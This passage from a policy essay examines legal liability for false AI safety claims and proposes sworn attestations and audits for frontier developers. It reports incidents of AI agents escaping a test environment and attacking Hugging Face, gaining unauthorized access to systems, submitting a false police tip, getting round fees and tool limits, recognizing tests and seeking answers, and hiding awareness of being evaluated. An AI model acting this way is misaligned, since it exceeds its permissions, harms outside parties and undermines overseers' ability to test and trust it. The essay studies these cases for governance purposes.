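The ban is wider than most false-statement crimes. It covers statements that are literally true but misleading. In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court held that the bank-loan statute doesn't cover such statements. The attorney general also doesn't have to prove that anyone knew a statement was false. Suppose a developer's website says that the company tests every model for whether it can help make biological weapons, but staff skipped the test for one model. The manager who approved the page believed the claim but never asked the testing team.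 Although the company made the statement in good faith, the exception wouldn't apply if a court found it unreasonable to publish the claim without checking.

However, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for any large developer. If a false claim about testing let a company release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, the company would profit even if the attorney general was certain to detect the claim and obtained the maximum fine for a single violation. A company that repeated the claim many times might face several fines.

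The fine also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. No employee has to pay the fine either, so the personal sanction, S, in the signer's calculation is close to zero.

The EU's maximum fine is much more likely to deter a large company. A developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would cost it €30 million on average.

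Connecticut's recent law, SB 5, instead requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of what employees have reported internally about catastrophic risk. Officers who have received these summaries can't easily claim they didn't know about a danger that employees had described. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could use the summaries to argue that a company knew its public statements were false.

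### Federal proposals

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. The summary doesn't mention certification by an officer.

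The civil penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that took 90 days to correct one violation could owe $90 million. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and willfully disobeying a suspension order would be a crime.

The bill would probably make some lies about safety criminal too, although this isn't in the summary. Developers would have to report incidents and catastrophic risks to a federal official, so § 1001 would apply. Section 1001 generally doesn't apply to SB 53 reports, which developers send to a state office.

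The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the state laws the Act targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that federal legislators were still debating whether to require independent security audits of the most powerful models (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its new term begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

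Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said this part was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

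### Older laws against lying

AI developers can already face legal action for false statements under laws that don't mention AI. Section 1001 covers what they tell federal agencies, and securities law covers what they tell investors, including buyers of shares in private companies. Consumer protection law covers what they tell the public. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025.

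The FTC can use its powers over deceptive business practices to investigate AI developers. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Witnesses in these investigations testify under oath, so executives may have to swear to facts about safety even though no annual form requires them to.

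### Cruise's account of an accident

In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not disclose the dragging, even though federal and state rules required the company to report what had happened. The public learned the full story after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit.

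Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed important parts of the case to proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge found that Cruise's public statements differed enough from the regulatory record to support the investors' claims that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud.

However, Cruise's first report to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had filed a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Officials could prove the omission because the car had recorded the accident on video. So a mandatory report is most useful for exposing a false public statement if someone can check the report too.

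Cruise had also described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". The judge found that investors could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines Level 4, but not over "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public and to watch for words such as "all" and "every" that make a claim testable. This is sensible legal advice, but companies that follow it may tell the public less about safety. The SolarWinds case might encourage the same kind of displacement.

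### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation and deceptive trade practices, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida could sue Altman without a signed certification from him. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

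California's case concerns what OpenAI said about its internal testing. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

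If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, the promise was much more specific than Massey Energy's statement that it strove to comply with safety rules, and an outsider's evidence could contradict it. OpenAI told the Associated Press that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

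The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A developer that had not reported them would have given the state less evidence against it. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

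### SB 53 has yet to produce a penalty

Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had made the first public accusation under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. If the group was right, OpenAI might have violated the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The accusation had no direct legal effect because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

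In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the state was working to hold developers accountable under SB 53 and older consumer laws. He sued OpenAI in November, but his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), described the case as one of unfair competition and public nuisance and did not mention SB 53. His office's other announcements that autumn did not report a penalty under SB 53 either.

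The state's unfair competition law has some advantages over SB 53 for a prosecutor. The attorney general can ask the court to make OpenAI change its testing and give up any profits from unlawful conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. He can also challenge claims about ordinary cybersecurity without first showing that they concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The unfair competition law also covers illegal business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a case under it. But the attorney general is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53.

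## Which AI safety claims could be sworn, and how they would be checked

California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone at an AI company to swear to the company's safety claims about a model's dangers, testing or safeguards. A legislature that wanted to add an oath would have to choose which claims the oath should cover. Some claims are about facts that can be checked against a log, but others are opinions or predictions, which prosecutors can rarely prove to be lies.

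### Records, processes, judgments and forecasts

| Kind of claim | Example | What would prove that the signer lied |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "We ran these tests, with these results" | Logs that show different tests or results, and a message telling the signer so |
| Process | "We followed our published framework" | A step that the framework required, and proof that the signer knew staff had skipped it |
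| Judgment | "The risk is acceptable" | Proof that the signer privately thought the risk unacceptable |
| Forecast | "The model will not cause serious harm" | Proof that the signer expected serious harm when signing |

Test records are the best candidates for an oath, because computers log most tests as they run. But a true record can still mislead if it leaves out some runs. For example, a developer could test five times whether a model can help make a biological weapon, get scores of 12, 14, 15, 31 and 33, and report only the 12. The signer should therefore have to swear that the record includes every run.

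A claim that a company followed its framework can only be as specific as the framework itself. If the framework requires a certain test before release, the dates of the test and the release can show whether the company complied. A requirement for "appropriate" safeguards is as hard to check as the similar wording in SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or from dropping a commitment by publishing a new version. An officer of that company could truthfully swear that it had followed its framework. The signer should at least have to attach the version that applied and list any changes since the last filing.

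Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its summer 2025 models "do not pose a significant risk" of a kind of sabotage. This is a judgment, and "significant" has no agreed threshold, but outsiders can check the reasoning. METR, an evaluation organization, read an unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the evidence was adequate and the analysis rigorous. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it can't show that anyone lied. A legislature could instead make a company officer swear to the facts behind the judgment, such as which test results the officer read and which staff disagreed in writing.

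Forecasts are the claims least suited to sworn statements, because the outcome is very weak evidence of what the signer believed. Suppose an officer honestly thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will cause serious harm, and swears that it won't. The estimate may still have been right even if the harm happens, since about one in 100 such estimates should turn out that way. And if no harm happens, an officer who swore the same thing while privately expecting harm would look just as honest.

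### One sentence and a false police tip

Suppose a legislature required an officer of each frontier developer to sign this:

> I declare under penalty of perjury that no model acted on an outside system without approval during our testing this year.

It sounds like a record and is short enough for anyone to understand. Suppose an Anthropic officer had signed it on July 20, 2026.

Two days earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the tip, in which the model began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone "matching the description". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During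 Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. Anthropic thought the model was making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it from the company on October 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

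The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. The company grouped them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

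There had been worse incidents earlier in the year. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first happened in January, but Anthropic began the review of transcripts that led to these discoveries only on July 23. (A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did.)

The officer's sentence would therefore have been false on July 20, but an officer who believed it would have committed no crime. Signing the same sentence on September 1 would probably have been perjury, because Anthropic had published three of the cybersecurity incidents on July 30. The officer would still not have known about the police tip.

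A prosecutor might ask why nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That may have been careless, but carelessness does not meet the legal standard for willful blindness.

The wording is also a problem. The model's instructions told it not to log in or share personal information, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, so an officer could argue that the tip was not sent "without approval". The sentence also covers only "testing", so it would leave out one of the October cases, in which an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model got into a state agency's database without paying the fee. OpenAI has had similar difficulty deciding what to report, and told Infosecurity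 Magazine that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) when it appears in training or testing.

### The same attestation, redrafted

A better version would have the officer swear to what the company did to find such cases:

> Annex A lists every set of runs in which we or our contractors tested or used a model from January 1 to June 30, and marks those whose full logs we kept. In July we searched these logs. Annex B describes our method and gives the number of logs we searched, how many the search flagged and how many a person read. Annex C lists every case we know of, from this search or any other source, in which a model submitted a form, ran a command or changed data on an outside system without our written approval, or got around a restriction set by us or by the system's owner. I have read the annexes and asked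 the heads of testing and security whether they are complete. Their answers are in Annex D.

Annex A covers all runs, not only those with internet access, because a company can be wrong about which runs had access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. The search missed others from runs that had also been online, including the January incident, which Anthropic found in August.

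The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed them. On September 9 Anthropic reported that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Nineteen days later it found the police tip. This finding doesn't contradict the report, since Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, but it shows why Annex C has no severity threshold. Without a threshold, the list is longer and includes many cases as trivial as a shortened link.

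If an Anthropic officer had signed this version at the end of July, it could have been true even with the police tip and the January incident missing from Annex C, because nobody at the company knew about them. But a regulator reading Annex B would have seen that the company had searched 141,000 transcripts out of hundreds of millions, which the original sentence would not have revealed.

Lying would also be easier to prove. Investigators could compare the number of transcripts in Annex B with the computer records of the search, or find an email in which someone told the signer about a case missing from Annex C.

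### Logs, unreleased models and people who can check

SB 53 gives regulators little of what they would need to check a sworn safety claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

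A check has to start with the company's logs, so a law would have to set a minimum period for keeping them. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months after it happened, and a company that deleted its logs after three months could not have found it.

Random sampling, which works well for common faults, would be a poor way to check a search for rare ones. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan did not flag and finds no incidents. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts contains an incident, but that could still be more than 400,000 transcripts. Planting 100 invented incidents in the logs and running the search again would be more useful. If the search finds 90 of them, and it had previously found nine real incidents, it has probably missed about one real incident. This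 works only if the invented incidents resemble the real ones. When Anthropic tested its new safeguards, they blocked every case in its October report, but a test on known cases can't show how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

Auditors would also need access to models that aren't on sale. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the January incident, and an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy of the form failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. An auditor who tested only released products would have missed both incidents.

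Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the most detailed proposal for such audits. Independent auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information, including the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company and not just one model. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

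- At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- At the next level, which they recommend soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements.
- The top two levels require auditors to take still less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither was feasible when the proposal came out in January 2026.

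At the lower levels, an auditor who asks for all the logs has to trust that the company has handed them all over. A sworn statement that it has done so would help, because deliberately withholding any would then be a crime. An oath could therefore support the kind of audit that is possible now, but not replace it.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A yearly attestation has the same weakness, so signers should have to name the exact model versions they describe and correct the filing when they learn something new.

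Audits need independence as well as access. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more accurately when the factories no longer chose or paid them. AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest, which suggests they would respond in the same way. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against companies seeking out lenient auditors, research into other ways to pay auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

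Anthropic's arrangements with METR have changed quickly. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR had agreed to those terms before the new arrangement described in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The new arrangement gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV, six METR employees now have company computers and office space. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it hides.

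This is much closer to verification, but customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion for privileged information could matter a great deal if a company has its lawyers investigate an incident, since some of the resulting documents may then be privileged. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

There is some evidence, though from only one case, that outside review exposes errors. Preparing material to share with METR led Anthropic to discover the transcripts missing from its July search, and with them an incident the company had missed.

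Auditors will still miss things that employees know. The MORSECORP case began with the company's head of security, not with a routine check, and an AI researcher could similarly know that somebody had left a case out of Annex C. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let an employee raise a doubt without becoming a whistleblower.

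### Writing down the decisions

Logs record what a model did, but not why the company still released it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers also document how they manage risk. Under the proposal, the US government's voluntary AI risk guidelines would require companies to record the trade-offs they make and their reasons for them. The paper suggests that a federal body could certify companies that do this. The proposal draws partly on aviation, where software makers must keep documents that let authorities trace and audit the software throughout its life.

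These records would make judgments somewhat easier to check. If a company released a model despite a worrying test result, the records would show who knew about the result and what they thought of it. An officer could then swear that the records were complete.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation would also reduce a responsible developer's legal liability. They rely partly on research in the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can have this effect. Applying that finding to AI developers is an inference. The same records could also help convict a signer who ignored a warning in them, which gives a less responsible developer a reason to record less.

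### When a true test result misleads

Even a complete and honest record is of little use if the test was weak. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depends on measurements that don't exist yet. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control, how far AI is speeding up its own development, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Two developers could therefore truthfully swear that their models had passed a "biological weapons test" even if one test was far harder than the other. For now, a signer should have to attach the test itself as well as the result, at least in a confidential filing.

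Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking and searched for the answers. It tried this in 18 separate runs, mostly without success. The rate was 0.24% when one agent worked alone and 0.87% when several worked together, so the effect on an average score would be small, but the model was still able to identify the test.

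A test of dangerous behavior could mislead if the model recognized the test and behaved well because of it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found awareness of its situation that the model often did not mention in its answers. A developer could run 1,000 tests, see no dangerous behavior and truthfully report that, even though the model would act differently in real use.

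A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

An oath can't solve this problem, because the signer doesn't know how the model would have behaved outside the test. But the signer can swear to whether the testers looked for signs that the model had recognized that it was being tested, how they looked, and what they found.

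### Objections

An oath could make companies disclose less. Lawyers already advise developers to avoid testable claims, and an officer facing prison would have more reason to follow that advice. Anthropic published its fairly detailed October report voluntarily, and it might have published less if each statement could have led to a prosecution. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring an oath only for a prescribed form and leaving other public statements to civil law. Khan wants disclosure rules to specify the fields a developer must fill in, and suggests that developers file an unredacted version confidentially so that a regulator can check it for omissions. Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete.

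A more serious problem is that a company might test less, because a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to put in Annex C. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Applying this finding to AI developers is an inference, but their incentive is much like the one Arlen described for internal audits. The redrafted attestation weakens that incentive a little, because a company that did not search would have to say so. A law would probably also need to require a minimum amount of testing and searching, and to treat disclosed incidents much more leniently than hidden ones.

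The company might also scapegoat the signer. A head of safety who can't delay a release or hire more reviewers is convenient to blame when something goes wrong. A law can require a more senior signer, as SB 1047 would have done, and Annex D would show who had vouched for what. The knowledge requirement protects honest signers from conviction, but they could still face a case as long as the one against SolarWinds' security chief. Some honest people would go through such cases under any of these designs.

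For small developers, the main burden would be the audit. Khan describes the audits and pre-release tests in OpenAI's proposal as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to enter the frontier. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a company's yearly revenue if it earned $500 million, but 10% if it earned $20 million. The sworn form would cost small developers much less, since a company with one model has fewer runs to list. Legislators could require yearly audits only above a revenue threshold and have a public agency spot-check everyone else. They shouldn't exempt small developers altogether, because a small company's model can be dangerous too.

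Finally, few prosecutors could judge whether a test of a model's ability to design a virus was sound. They wouldn't have to if the oath covered only records, since dated emails could show that an officer knew of an incident missing from the list. Prosecutors would still need experts to explain the logs, and the coal dust cases show that disputes between experts can go badly for the government. Claims that a search was "thorough" or a safeguard "adequate" are better left to a civil regulator with technical staff.

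### Three designs compared

Suppose a developer knows that one of its models attacked an outside system during testing. Disclosing the attack would delay a release and cost the developer $5 million. If the developer hides it, there is a one-in-ten chance that the regulator finds out and the developer loses $20 million.

Under a bare sworn statement, hiding the attack costs the developer $2 million on average, which is less than disclosing it would cost, so the developer hides it. An audit might raise the chance of discovery to one in three. A "certify or disclose exceptions" form, like the one New York uses for cybersecurity, lets the officer report the attack truthfully and still file. If the law also spares developers who disclose promptly from penalties and long delays, the cost of disclosure might fall to $1.5 million.

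| Design | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sworn statement | $5 million | $2 million | Hide |
| Sworn statement with audit | $5 million | $6.7 million | Disclose |
| Certify or disclose exceptions | $1.5 million | $2 million | Disclose, by a small margin |
| Exceptions form with audit | $1.5 million | $6.7 million | Disclose |

The figures are invented, and the developer discloses the attack on the exceptions form only because disclosure is treated leniently. If disclosure still cost $5 million, the developer would hide the attack even with a box for exceptions. A signer could also abuse the form by writing that "other incidents may have occurred", so the form should require the date, the model, the system affected and what the company did about it for each exception.

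The designs differ more for incidents that nobody at the company has found, such as the police tip before September 28. A bare statement does nothing to uncover these incidents, and an exceptions form does little more unless it also requires a search. An audit can uncover them, either directly or by making the company prepare its logs for someone else to read.

The exceptions form with an audit therefore looks best, but this is an inference from other industries, since no government has tried any of these designs on AI developers. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for independent audits, though it tested them on factories. The evidence for exceptions forms is weaker, because we can't tell from New York's cases whether its form made firms more honest.

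Legislators could introduce the form before the audits. Developers already have many of the logs it would cover, whereas Khan expects that building a body of qualified assessors and agreeing on how to test for the worst risks will take years. In the meantime, a regulator could send a few technical staff to check randomly chosen entries in Annexes A and B. Researchers would find it hard to measure the effect by comparing companies, because there are only about five frontier labs. They could learn more by auditing randomly chosen sets of test runs within each company, without telling it in advance, and counting the incidents the officers had left out.
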